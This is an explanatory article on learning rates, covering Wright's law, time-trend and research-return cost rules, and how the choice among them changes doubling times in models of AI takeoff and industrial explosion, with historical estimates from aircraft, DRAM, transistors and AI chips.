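# Learning-rate assumptions in models of AI takeoff and industrial explosion

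## What a learning rate is and why takeoff models need one

In the economics of technology, a learning rate is the percentage by which a product's unit cost falls each time the total number ever made doubles. With a learning rate of 20%, the two-thousandth unit costs 20% less than the thousandth, and the four-thousandth costs 20% less again. (The term has an unrelated meaning in neural network training.) Forecasters have long used learning rates to project the prices of products such as solar panels, and now also use them to project how fast an economy would grow once AI and robots could do most human work.

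If robots can do every job in a robot factory and in the mines, steelworks and power stations behind it, how fast their number grows depends on the cost of making each new one. Binder (2026) calculates in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of a worker who costs $30 an hour pays for itself in six weeks. At half the price, it would take three weeks. The factories, machine tools and power supply cost far more than the robots, and once Binder includes them, a fully automated economy doubles its output roughly every year. Even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would hardly change that doubling time, because they make up a small part of the total. Growth therefore depends mostly on the cost of the whole industrial system needed to make another robot.

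Binder's calculation holds technology fixed at 2017 American production methods, which amounts to a learning rate of zero. He expects that assumption to fail within a few doublings. A modeller who drops it has to decide how fast costs fall and what makes them fall.

### Takeoff, compute and industrial explosion

Forecasters use "takeoff" to mean the transition from AI that has large but partial effects on the economy to AI that can do nearly all the work people do. In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Tom Davidson measures it as the number of years from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could automate all of them.

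In Davidson's compute-centric model, an AI system's capability depends on how much computing power goes into it and how efficiently its algorithms use that power. Davidson calculates the "effective compute" of the largest training run by multiplying the quality of the software, the dollars spent on computing, and the number of operations each dollar buys. The last of these, FLOP per dollar, is the usual measure of chip price-performance (a FLOP is one arithmetical operation). If chips get cheaper faster, takeoff is shorter, other things being equal. *GATE* (2025), a model from the research group Epoch AI, includes a feedback loop in which investment buys computing power and research, computing power automates tasks, automation raises output, and part of the extra output is reinvested in AI.

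An industrial explosion, the physical counterpart of AI takeoff, is rapid and accelerating growth in production once AI and robots can build more robots, factories and chips. The two overlap because factories make chips, but takeoff depends mostly on the price of computation, while an industrial explosion depends on the price of nearly everything that industry makes for its own use.

### Wright's law

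Theodore Wright described the pattern behind learning rates in 1936, in a study of airplanes. Wright's law is the rule that unit cost falls by a constant percentage with each doubling of cumulative output, that is, of all units ever made. As a formula:

cost = C₁ × Q^(−b)

Here C₁ is the cost of the first unit, Q is cumulative output and b is the learning exponent. Doubling Q multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so the learning rate equals 1 − 2^(−b). Equivalently, b = −log₂(1 − learning rate), so a 20% learning rate gives b = −log₂(0.8), or about 0.322.

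| Learning rate | Learning exponent b | Cost after a tenfold rise in cumulative output |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.152 | 70% of the original |
| 20% | 0.322 | 48% |
| 30% | 0.515 | 31% |
| 50% | 1.000 | 10% |

Some papers report the learning rate and others the exponent, so readers can easily mistake an exponent of 0.32 for a 32% learning rate.

Because the law counts doublings, the effect of new production on cost depends heavily on prior experience, the cumulative output that already exists when a model starts. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, with output doubling every six months, and 33 million wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners. If humanoid output had followed the same trend in earlier years, the world's cumulative total by the end of 2025 would have been around 21,000. Making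 another million humanoids would then take more than five doublings and, at a 20% learning rate, cut their unit cost by about 70%, while another million wheeled robots would cut theirs by less than 1%.

Many writers use "experience curve" as another name for Wright's law. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) instead uses "experience curve" for any plot of cost against cumulative production, whatever its shape, and "Wright's law" for the hypothesis that the plot follows a power law like the one above. The plot alone doesn't show that the curve will keep its shape or that making more units lowers the cost, and each of these claims needs a separate argument.

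### Output, research or the calendar

The usual argument that higher production causes costs to fall is learning by doing. As a firm or an industry makes more of something, its engineers and workers find better ways to make it. On this view, a surge in robot production would itself make robots cheaper.

Other modellers tie costs to research. They use the return to research, r, which is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input, R. Cost then falls in proportion to R^(−r). Davidson fits a rule of this type to the history of computer hardware and gets an r of about 5, so each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research doubles FLOP per dollar about five times, which cuts the cost of a computation by about 97%. This figure isn't comparable with a learning rate of 20%, because it is per doubling of research spending rather than of units made,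 and cumulative hardware research spending had lately been growing by only about 5% a year.

The simplest rule is that cost falls by a fixed percentage every year, regardless of how much anyone builds or spends. Moore's law, named after the engineer Gordon Moore, usually refers to the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, but economists who study technology also use the name for any steady exponential decline in cost. The approach goes back decades in growth theory. Geanakoplos recounts in *Arrow's "Learning by Doing" and Complexity Economics* that Robert Solow and other economists of the 1950s and early 1960s needed technological progress to explain two centuries of rising output, and treated it as a function of time determined outside their models.

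In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson applied that approach to AI in an early formal model of an economy where machines can replace human workers. In the main model, computer prices halve every two years, both before and after machines take over human jobs. With parameters that Hanson considered conservative, machine intelligence raises the growth rate of world output from 4.3% to 45% a year and cuts its doubling time from 16 years to 18 months. Such an economy would buy computers at a far higher rate than before, but their price in the model still halves every two years.

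### Why past data rarely separate the rules

It is hard to tell from historical data which rule is right, because the rules give nearly the same answer for most products. Devendra Sahal pointed out the reason in 1979. If cumulative output Q grows at a steady exponential rate g, it is proportional to e^(gt), where t is time in years. Wright's law then makes cost proportional to e^(−bgt). This is a time trend, with cost falling at a yearly rate equal to the learning exponent b times the growth rate of output.

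If a product's output has grown by 40% a year for a long time, its cumulative output has also grown by 40% a year, or about 0.49 doublings. At a learning rate of 20%, each year multiplies the cost by 1.4^(−0.322), or 0.897, a fall of about 10%. An analyst who ignored Wright's law and fitted a constant yearly decline to the same prices would also find a 10% fall, and would fit the data equally well.

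Real data come close to this textbook case. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) collected between 10 and 39 years of cost and production data for 62 technologies, from beer to transistors. They fitted each rule to the data up to various earlier dates and compared its forecasts with later costs. Wright's law did best, with the time trend close behind. The gap between the rules was about a tenth of the variation between technologies. Cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, and the rates of cost decline closely matched Sahal's formula. They also tried a rule that combines learning with a time trend. It forecast badly despite fitting past data well, which they took as a sign of how hard it is to separate the two effects.

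In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) showed that if Wright's law is true, its forecasts beat the time trend only when the growth of cumulative production has varied a lot. Steady growth leaves too little variation to estimate the exponent well. Growth was mostly steady across the 51 products and technologies they studied.

The same difficulty affects the research rule. Davidson's fit has cumulative spending growing 5% a year and a return of 5, which implies that FLOP per dollar grows by about 25% a year and doubles in a little under three years. Bio Anchors, an earlier framework for forecasting advanced AI, simply extrapolated a doubling every two and a half years.

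A good fit between output and cost would also not show which one causes the other. Lafond and colleagues note that people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper, so some of the link may run from cost to output. Larger factories, cheaper inputs and research also lower costs, and they tend to accompany rising production. Lafond and colleagues also cite work by Magee and others on fields where costs fell exponentially even though experience, measured by yearly patents, did not grow exponentially. If part of the historical decline in costs had other causes and would have happened on its own schedule, a modeller who attributes the whole correlation to learning by doing will overstate how much a sudden rise in robot production cuts costs.

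### What happens when growth speeds up

The two rules give different forecasts as soon as output growth changes. Both fit the record perfectly for the earlier product with 40% yearly output growth and a 20% learning rate. The table shows that product's unit cost under each rule ten years after its output growth changes, with today's cost as 100.

| Yearly output over the next ten years | Time trend | Wright's law |
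|---|---|---|
| Stays flat | 34 | 65 |
| Grows 40% a year, as before | 34 | 34 |
| Doubles every year | 34 | 13 |
| Quadruples every year | 34 | 2 |

Denain and Rivière report a pace of quadrupling every year for humanoids, though they doubt that such a small and unusual market can tell us much about the future. The choice of rule makes little difference in a business-as-usual forecast, but an industrial explosion would put many ordinary products in the bottom rows of the table at once, where the choice changes the answer severalfold.

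Under Wright's law, costs respond gradually when production speeds up. When output starts to double every year, cost falls by about 13% in the first year instead of the full 20%, because past production is still large relative to the new units. By the fourth year, cost is falling by 19% a year. Research also responds gradually, especially when the past total has been growing slowly. Davidson calculates that if yearly hardware research spending switched from 5% growth to 17%, the growth of cumulative spending would take about eight years to pass 10%.

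The table also treats output as given, but in a takeoff model output depends on cost. When robots and chips get cheaper, people build more of them. Under Wright's law, that added production makes the next ones cheaper still, a feedback loop that a time trend leaves out.

Hanson tested how much this matters by replacing the time trend with learning by doing, both for computer prices and for technology in general. The exponent for computers was 0.89, equivalent to a learning rate of 46%, with experience measured by adding up the computers in use over time. Hanson chose the exponents so that the new version reproduced the same past as the old one, with world output doubling every 16 years and computer prices halving every two. He then let machines take over a small share of human work, which lowered the weight of human labor in production from 0.25 to 0.241. This shortens the doubling time of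 world output from 16 years to 14 with the time trend, but to 13 months with learning by doing. At a weight of 0.24, the learning version has no steady growth rate, and growth keeps accelerating. Hanson went back to the time trend for the rest of the paper because he wanted conservative estimates.

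## How falling costs change doubling times

The feedback loop between production and cost is easiest to follow in an imaginary economy that contains only machines, which do all the work of making more machines. Each "machine" is a robot plus its share of the factories, mines and power stations that keep it working.

### The production loop

Let K be the number of machines. Each new one takes c machine-years of work, and the existing machines spend a share s of their time on building. They therefore add sK/c machines a year. With g as shorthand for s/c, the stock grows at the rate

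dK/dt = gK

As long as s and c stay constant, the stock grows exponentially, with a doubling time of 0.69/g (0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2). If a machine takes 1.44 machine-years to build and all machines spend all their time building more machines, the stock doubles every year. If they spend half their time on other things, it doubles every two years. Binder gets a similar result from a far more detailed calculation covering 402 industries, in which an economy that reinvests half its output doubles every 20 months.

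Machine-years are a better unit of cost than dollars here because prices would fall throughout such an economy. Binder tracks physical output for the same reason.

Now suppose c follows Wright's law. If the stock K can stand in for cumulative output, cost falls in proportion to K^(−b), and the equation becomes

dK/dt = gK(K/K₀)^b

where K₀ is the starting stock and g is now the growth rate at the start. Whenever the stock is twice as large, it grows 2^b times as fast in percentage terms. The second doubling therefore takes 2^(−b) times as long as the first, the third 2^(−b) times as long as the second, and so on. Since 2^(−b) equals 1 minus the learning rate, a learning rate of 20% makes each doubling take 80% as long as the one before.

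The table shows how this adds up over ten doublings, which multiply the stock by 1,024, when the first doubling takes a year.

| Learning rate | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 52 weeks | 10 years |
| 10% | 20 weeks | 6.5 years |
| 20% | 7 weeks | 4.5 years |
| 30% | 2 weeks | 3.2 years |

Raising the learning rate from zero to 10% shortens the time by three and a half years, while raising it from 20% to 30% shortens it by little more than one. If every case starts with the same growth rate instead of the same first doubling time, the times are somewhat shorter, at 6.2, 4.0 and 2.7 years for learning rates of 10%, 20% and 30%.

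Human population growth is a precedent for shortening doubling times. In the rounded figures in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), the population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million in the year 0. The next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years, bringing it to 6.4 billion in 2000. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill attribute this acceleration to larger populations having both more farmers and more people thinking of better ways to farm, so twice as many people could grow more than twice as much food.

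### When the equation reaches infinity

With a 20% learning rate and a first doubling of one year, successive doublings take 1, 0.8, 0.64 years and so on. This infinite series adds up to five years, so according to the equation the stock becomes infinite five years after the start, which is called a finite-time singularity. At a learning rate of 10% the singularity comes after ten years, and at 30% after three years and four months.

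Solow (1994), in *Perspectives on Growth Theory*, used the same equation to criticize growth models in which output is exactly proportional to capital. He raised the exponent on capital slightly, from 1 to 1.05. An economy that invests a tenth of its output, and has capital worth about one year's output, would then reach infinite output in about 200 years. An exponent of 1.05 corresponds to a learning rate of 3.4%. At that learning rate, the machine economy, which starts out doubling every year, would reach the singularity in about 29 years.

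Solow warned against taking such dates literally. He objected to assuming exactly constant returns, because even the smallest departure from that assumption changes the character of the model. The production loop is similarly sensitive, since it grows at a steady exponential rate only if b is exactly zero.

A singularity is best read as a sign that the equation no longer applies. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone who works with such models expects the quantity to reach infinity, and notes that physicists often take singularities to mark where a model must break down. In the 20% case, the twentieth doubling would take five days and the thirtieth less than 14 hours. Long before that, the time needed to pour concrete or ship steel would matter more than the cost of a machine. The equation may still describe the early doublings well, so its forecast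 of when the stock will be a hundred times larger deserves more attention than the date on which it predicts an infinite stock.

### Prior experience and costs that do not fall

The equation uses the stock in place of cumulative output, which treats the machines now running as the only ones ever made. If prior experience is instead 15 times the starting stock, the first doubling of the stock raises cumulative output only from 15 to 16 times the starting stock. At a 20% learning rate, that cuts cost by about 2% instead of 20%. The stock has to double four times before cumulative output doubles once. After that, the two grow at almost the same rate, and costs fall nearly as fast per doubling of the stock as in the simple loop.

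Manufacturers have far more experience building steelworks, machine tools and power stations than humanoid robots, so a modeller who applies the humanoid's short production history to the whole system will project cost declines much too early.

Some costs may also never fall. If 30% of the initial cost is fixed and the rest follows Wright's law with a 20% learning rate, ten doublings of cumulative production bring the total down to 37.5% of its starting level. If all of the cost followed Wright's law, the total would fall to 11%. The next table compares the two complications, again with a 20% learning rate and a first doubling that takes one year.

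| Version of the production loop | Cost after ten doublings | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Simple loop | 11% of the original | 4.5 years |
| Prior experience 15 times the starting stock | 26% | 6.8 years |
| 30% of the initial cost never falls | 37.5% | 6.3 years |
| Both | 48% | 7.8 years |

Without learning, the result was ten years, so the two complications together remove more than half of the time that learning saved. The version with a fixed cost ends with more expensive machines than the version with prior experience, but it finishes sooner because its costs fall early, when doublings are slow and shortening one saves the most time.

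Prior experience postpones the singularity from year five to about year eight, whereas the fixed cost removes it. Once the other 70% of the cost has become negligible, machines stop getting cheaper, and the stock settles into exponential growth with a doubling time of about four months. A model that applies learning only to robots and holds the cost of buildings and power constant has a fixed cost of this kind.

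### Wear and construction time

Machines wear out, so some new ones only replace the old. Binder notes that people today consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and that most of the remainder replaces worn-out capital. Depreciation slows growth at any given cost, and if machines wore out faster than the economy could build them, the stock would shrink. As costs fall, replacement takes up a smaller share of the building effort, so each doubling shortens by slightly more than the learning rate alone would imply. Scrapped machines also count toward cumulative output, so an economy that frequently replaces its machines gains experience faster than its stock grows.

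In the equation, each new machine also starts work as soon as the existing machines have put in enough hours to build it. Real factories and power stations take months or years to build and produce nothing in the meantime. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, compare two populations of machines that copy themselves. The population doubles every cycle if each copy can begin building at once. If each copy must first wait a cycle, like the rabbits in Fibonacci's puzzle, growth settles at 62% a cycle, so each doubling takes 44% longer. When Binder adds construction delays to the industrial calculation, the doubling time lengthens from roughly one year to somewhat less than two.

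A delay also changes the long-run shape of growth. Ord calls the time needed to go once around a feedback loop its generation time. If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, say three months, at most four rounds fit into a year, and each adds a finite amount. Ord shows that no singularity is possible in that case, however much each round adds. Growth can still be superexponential, because falling costs in the production loop would let each round multiply the stock by a larger factor than the last. If costs stopped falling, that factor would stay the same and growth would become exponential.

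### The research loop

In the second kind of loop, technology improves because of research, and AI systems do the research. The stock of hardware can stay the same. What grows is R, the cumulative research input, and efficiency rises in proportion to R^r, where r is the return to research. Suppose that spending on research is fixed. When efficiency doubles, the same budget pays for twice as much AI research a year. The yearly addition to R is therefore proportional to efficiency, which gives

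dR/dt ∝ R^r

Each doubling of R requires twice as much new research as the one before, but the AI systems do that research 2^r times as fast, so the doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long. If r is 1, every doubling takes the same amount of time and growth is exponential. If r is above 1, each doubling is quicker than the last, and if r is below 1, each is slower.

Efficiency doubles r times for each doubling of R, so each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The results below use a first doubling of one year, as in the earlier tables.

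| Return to research (r) | Length of each doubling of efficiency relative to the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1,023 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 25 years |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 years |
| 2.0 | 0.71 | 3.3 years |

An r of about 1.5 gives the same schedule as a 20% learning rate in the production loop. But the research loop can also keep slowing down, which the simple production loop can't do at any positive learning rate. Small differences in r near the threshold have large effects. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of 1.2 for AI software, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Ten doublings would take two and a half years at the top of that range and about 18,000 years at the bottom.

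The threshold exists because research runs into diminishing returns. Ord recounts a simpler model from 1985 by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who left out diminishing returns. In his model, once AI systems take over the work of making computers faster, each doubling of computer speed halves the time to the next. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one and the third six months, with a singularity after four years. Ord notes that in practice, keeping Moore's law going has taken more and more researchers. The return to research, r, measures that growing difficulty, though treating r as constant means assuming that the difficulty grows in the same regular way forever.

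Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, state a general condition that covers both loops. They ask by what percentage the rate of improvement rises when the level of technology rises by 1%, with outside inputs held fixed. If the answer is more than 1%, growth speeds up, and if it is less, growth slows down. Applied to the stock of machines, the production loop gives 1 + b, which is above 1 for any positive b. For efficiency in the research loop the figure is 2 − 1/r, which is above 1 only if r is. (Ord uses the letter r for this percentage response instead of for the return to research, which invites confusion because the threshold is 1 either way.)

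Cunningham and colleagues report that when humans do the research, the response is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, so steady progress has needed an ever larger research effort. They roughly calculate that in AI, the new loop in which better models speed up research isn't yet strong enough to make up the difference. Each one-point gain on an index of model capabilities would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They put the actual figure at around 9% since coding agents appeared, and say it has been rising.

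They also describe a research counterpart of the cost that never falls. Suppose the compute needed to train a model is the sum of what two processes use, and AI can improve only one of them. Progress speeds up until the improved process uses almost no compute and the other uses nearly all of it. They call this temporary acceleration a growth spurt. During the spurt, measured returns could easily look high enough for lasting acceleration. Ord argues more generally that returns measured over a limited stretch can't settle whether an explosion will follow, unless one already knows the form of the equation.

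The need to do some research in sequence can also limit growth. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a robot factory trying to double its productivity. It can't do this in ten minutes, however many engineers it adds, because someone has to find, install and test each improvement before starting on the next. Better tools, such as an accurate simulator of the production line, would let more of this work happen in parallel. If those tools improve as fast as the research workforce grows, the usual condition on r still applies. If they improve somewhat more slowly, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If they improve only exponentially, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it climb further. Trammell thinks such tools have seldom been the main constraint, but that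 a sudden, large increase in AI researchers could make them one.

### Why the two thresholds differ

Trammell also explains why production and research differ. Doubling every input to a factory can double output, because the extra inputs can build a second factory. The same isn't guaranteed for research, since a second team that repeats the first team's work discovers nothing new. Production therefore starts exactly at the threshold for accelerating growth, and any fall in costs moves it past that threshold, whereas research must first overcome its diminishing returns. Davidson and colleagues make a similar argument about AI and robots that build chip factories. They argue that twice as many robots can build twice as many factories, so any improvement in robot technology makes growth accelerate. Leaving aside regulation and other human obstacles, they put the chance of acceleration at about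 80% for this loop and 50% for AI software research alone.

The claim that any positive learning rate is enough for production growth to accelerate depends on machines being able to multiply every input. If they can't, the loop starts below the threshold for acceleration. In the Cobb-Douglas function, the formula economists most often use to combine inputs, if an input that can't grow accounts for 10% of production costs, b has to exceed 0.10 before growth accelerates, which takes a learning rate of about 7%. If the share is 30%, the learning rate has to exceed about 19%.

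Researchers disagree about how large that share would be. Land and ores are the obvious candidates. Binder argues that mining makes up only about 1% of output, so even large increases in its cost would do little to slow growth. Davidson and colleagues accept that scarce resources could hold production back but note that innovation has more than made up for scarcity in the past. Human labor could be another such input if robots couldn't do some jobs. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could take it on, and production could grow 20-fold before running short of workers.

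The claim about research depends just as heavily on fixed spending. Suppose the machine economy spends a constant share of its output on research that makes machines cheaper to build. Cumulative research then grows in proportion to cumulative production, apart from the research and production people had already done. Cost falls as K^(−r), and r replaces b in the production equation. A return to research of 0.32, far below the threshold for the research loop on its own, would speed up growth as much as a learning rate of 20%.

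In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) analyze the general case, where research in one sector helps research in others and higher output funds more research. They show that growth accelerates if these technological and economic feedback loops are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, they automate all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors, and the model reaches a singularity within six years.

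## The historical estimates that modellers draw on

Most of the values that modellers use for b in the production loop and r in the research loop trace back to a handful of studies of aircraft, chips, chemicals and energy equipment. Those studies measured different things, and a rate that fits one model of memory chip can be far off for computing as a whole.

### Aircraft

Wright was director of engineering at the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) notes that his 1936 paper considered only improvements in manufacturing a fixed design. The original curve therefore describes factories getting better at building one model of plane, whereas takeoff models apply it to products whose designs keep changing.

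An opinion piece, Investment Officer's *Wright's law*, puts Wright's result at a 15% fall in cost per doubling. Henderson, in *The Experience Curve*, gives a fall of 10 to 15% per doubling in labor hours for wartime aircraft. His firm, the Boston Consulting Group, introduced the term "experience curve" in 1966 to distinguish the fall in a product's overall cost from the older finding about labor. Modellers of takeoff need the overall cost, so they depend on this later and broader claim.

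According to *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*, Wright's hypothesis also concerned an average, the cumulative average labor cost of all the planes built so far. If that average falls in proportion to Q^(−b), where Q is the number of planes built, the next plane costs about (1 − b) times the average. At a learning rate of 15%, b is 0.234, so the next plane costs about 77% of the average. After the first few planes, both figures fall by the same percentage per doubling, so the same learning rate applies to both. But using the average as the cost of the next plane gives a starting figure about 30% too high.

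Wright proposed three explanations for the fall in cost. Only one is clearly learning, and the other two could be ordinary economies of scale.

### Memory chips

For years the standard learning rate for semiconductors was 28%. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, found that economists had taken this figure from a 1983 report by the Office of Technology Assessment, which cited a 1974 *Business Week* article and a 1979 Commerce Department study. The Commerce Department had calculated it from a simple correlation between the average price of integrated circuits and total output, using data in a Morgan Stanley newsletter for 1964 to 1975, when the industry was new. Other early estimates ran from 7% to 36%, and the lowest rested on six annual observations.

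Irwin and Klenow had better data. They used quarterly shipments by 32 firms from 1974 to 1992, together with average selling prices, for seven generations of DRAM (the working memory in computers), from 4-kilobit to 16-megabit chips. But they had no data on what the chips cost to make. Prices include the firm's profit margin, so they can fall simply because competition has reduced that margin.

To get from one to the other, they assumed that firms compete by choosing how much to produce. In that case:

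cost = price × (1 − market share / 1.8)

The 1.8 is their baseline for how strongly demand responds to price. "Cost" here is net of the value of what the firm learns by making the chip. A monopolist's cost would be 44% of the price, and the cost of a firm with a tenth of the market would be 94%. If nine equal competitors joined a monopolist, the price would fall by 53% even with no learning. The industry roughly follows this pattern, since a single leader introduces each generation of chips and often faces up to 20 rivals later.

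| DRAM generation | Learning rate from price and world output | Learning rate from estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| 4K | 20% | 21% |
| 16K | 24% | 27% |
| 16K (5-volt) | 18% | 15% |
| 64K | 23% | 23% |
| 256K | 21% | 20% |
| 1M | 17% | 17% |
| 4M | 20% | 26% |
| 16M | 16% | 10% |

The estimates in the last column average 20%. For the 256K and 16M chips, the margin of error includes zero learning, although a second version of the model gives more precise estimates of 20% and 16%. The two columns are close because two errors in the simple method roughly cancel. The method counts shrinking margins as learning, but it also exaggerates firms' experience by assuming that they learn as much from their rivals' output as from their own. Irwin and Klenow found that a firm learns about three times as much from a chip it makes itself as from one that another firm makes, whatever country that other firm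 is in.

Most of the learning takes the form of rising yield, the share of chips that work. Early in a generation, up to 90% of chips may be faulty, and later the faulty share can drop below 10%. Going from 10% to 90% working chips cuts the cost of each working chip by 89%, as much as ten doublings at a 20% learning rate. After that, perfect yields would cut the remaining cost by only 10%. Yield gains are therefore limited within a generation, and manufacturers have to repeat much of the learning with each new one. Irwin and Klenow found that experience with one generation lowered the cost of the next in only two of seven cases, and the evidence for those two was marginal.

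*Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* traces the learning curve to deliberate work on raising yields and reducing costs. Higher volume does not raise yields by itself. An automated chip industry would need to do that work too, and modellers who tie cost to output alone assume that it gets done.

### Chips, transistors and operations

A learning rate of 20% per chip is a poor guide to the cost of computing, because each new generation of chips holds more transistors. Suppose that during a period of steady growth, cumulative chip output doubles, the cost of a chip falls by 20%, and the number of transistors on each chip quadruples. The cost per transistor then falls by 80%, and cumulative transistor output rises eightfold, or three doublings. The same factories therefore have a learning rate of 20% for cost per chip with each doubling of chip output, 80%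 for cost per transistor with each doubling of chip output, and about 42% for cost per transistor with each doubling of transistor output.

| Cost measured per | Output counted in | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | Chips | 20% |
| Transistor | Transistors | 42% |
| Transistor | Chips | 80% |

Any of these estimates can be used correctly in a model that counts output the same way. Mixing different measures of output, for example by applying the 80% rate to a forecast of transistor output, can give wrong results.

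Historical estimates differ in the same direction. For transistors, Lafond and colleagues estimate an exponent of 0.849 from 38 years of data, equivalent to a learning rate of 44%. A 37-year series for DRAM, which spans many generations, gives a learning rate of 38%, nearly twice Irwin and Klenow's average for a single generation.

For AI chips, the choice of unit determines whether the estimated learning rate is positive or negative. Epoch AI compares two chips from NVIDIA, the largest seller. Adjusted for inflation, the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did at its 2016 launch but delivers roughly 200 times the performance, so the price of a computation fell by about 97%. An analyst who used the price per chip would instead estimate a negative learning rate.

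"Computation" needs a definition as well. Chipmakers have increased operations per second partly by reducing the size of the numbers used from 16 bits to 4, which makes each operation less precise and means that it does less. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) finds that mixing these formats nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress, and considers it implausible that the number of bits could keep falling. Epoch AI avoids this problem by multiplying operations per second by the number of bits in each, so a switch from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers counts as progress only if the chip handles more bits per second.

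### How much products differ

The comparisons by Nagy and by Lafond cover far more products, but they aren't independent, because Lafond and colleagues took most of their data from a collection that Nagy and others built at the Santa Fe Institute. That collection comes from published experience curves and had already been limited to technologies with a significant rate of improvement. It therefore leaves out products whose costs didn't change, so a typical learning rate drawn from it is probably too high for industry as a whole.

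The median exponent among the 51 products is 0.605, a learning rate of 34%. The spread is very wide.

| Product | Yearly growth of cumulative output | Learning exponent | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isopropyl alcohol | 2% | 1.677 | 69% |
| Transistors | 79% | 0.849 | 44% |
| DRAM | 89% | 0.680 | 38% |
| Solar panels | 37% | 0.380 | 23% |
| Primary aluminum | 10% | 0.206 | 13% |
| Wind turbines | 43% | 0.071 | 5% |

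Isopropyl alcohol shows how such a figure can mislead. Its cost fell by about 4% a year while cumulative output grew by 2% a year, which implies a learning rate of 69%, meaning that each doubling of cumulative output cuts the cost by 69%. But costs probably fell for reasons that had little to do with volume. High estimates from slow-growing industries are the riskiest to use in models of an industrial explosion, because these models assume that the quantity of such mature products doubles very quickly.

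Another difficulty is that records seldom go back to the first unit, so Lafond and colleagues estimate earlier output by dividing the first recorded year's production by its growth rate. This adds two and a half years' worth of production for a product growing at 40% a year, and 50 years' worth for one growing at 2%. The larger addition makes later output small in comparison, which raises the estimated exponent.

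Nagy and colleagues report that the square root of the logarithmic error in their test forecasts grows linearly with the length of the forecast, typically by 2.5% a year (abstract quoted in *Technological Parasitism*, 2019). So the error grows by more with each added year.

Lafond and colleagues went further and derived how large the errors ought to be. When experience keeps growing at its old pace, their formula is approximately:

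variance of the error = σ² × (h + h²/m)

Here h is the number of years ahead, m is the number of yearly changes in the data, and σ is the size of a typical yearly surprise in the logarithm of cost. The h term comes from future shocks, and the h²/m term comes from error in the estimated exponent. With only five yearly changes in the data, uncertainty about the exponent contributes twice as much variance to a ten-year forecast as future shocks do.

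For transistors, σ is 0.226. With all 37 yearly changes in the data, the formula gives a typical ten-year error of a factor of 2.2 in either direction, which is modest compared with the fall in cost of about 145-fold per decade. With five yearly changes, the typical error rises to a factor of 3.4.

The uncertainty grows if production speeds up. When experience grows k times as fast as before, the second term becomes k² times as large. If transistor output began to quadruple every year, k would be about 2.4, and the ten-year error based on five yearly changes would rise from a factor of 3.4 to about 12. These calculations assume that Wright's law is true and that the forecaster knows future output, but even then the method is least reliable for a young product whose output starts to grow explosively.

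### AI chips and robots

Epoch AI found that the performance buyers got per dollar spent on AI chips rose by 49% a year between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. It rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as NVIDIA's Blackwell generation took over. The prices used for NVIDIA chips include a high margin, while those for Google's and Amazon's own chips are what the companies pay their manufacturing partners. A shift in spending between the two groups would therefore change the average performance per dollar even if production costs stayed the same.

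Sahal's formula can convert this time trend into a learning rate, given the growth rate of cumulative computing power. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. If cumulative computing power grew at the same pace, the exponent would be ln(1.49)/ln(2.5), or 0.44, and the learning rate would be 26%. The confidence interval for the time trend alone widens this estimate to a range of 21% to 32%.

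The 26% figure isn't a usable estimate of learning. It comes from three years dominated by one change of chip generation, and modellers can't separate the effect of output from the effects of research or time over such a short period of fast growth. The figure also depends on counting computing power rather than chips. The five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by the end of 2025, and the number of chips was growing more slowly than their combined computing power because newer chips were more powerful. Modellers who want a rate per doubling for AI chips still have to use older semiconductor data or infer one from a time trend.

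These studies provide no usable learning rate for robots. None of the 51 products that Lafond and colleagues list is an industrial or humanoid robot. The 86% learning rate for cars, which might seem similar to robots, can't be used to estimate what another million robots would cost, because the automotive series tracks a measure of performance instead of cost and counts distance driven as experience. A modeller who borrows a rate from the rest of the list can justify anything from 5% (wind turbines) to 23% (solar panels) or more, depending on which product they assume robots will resemble.

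### The research behind Moore's law

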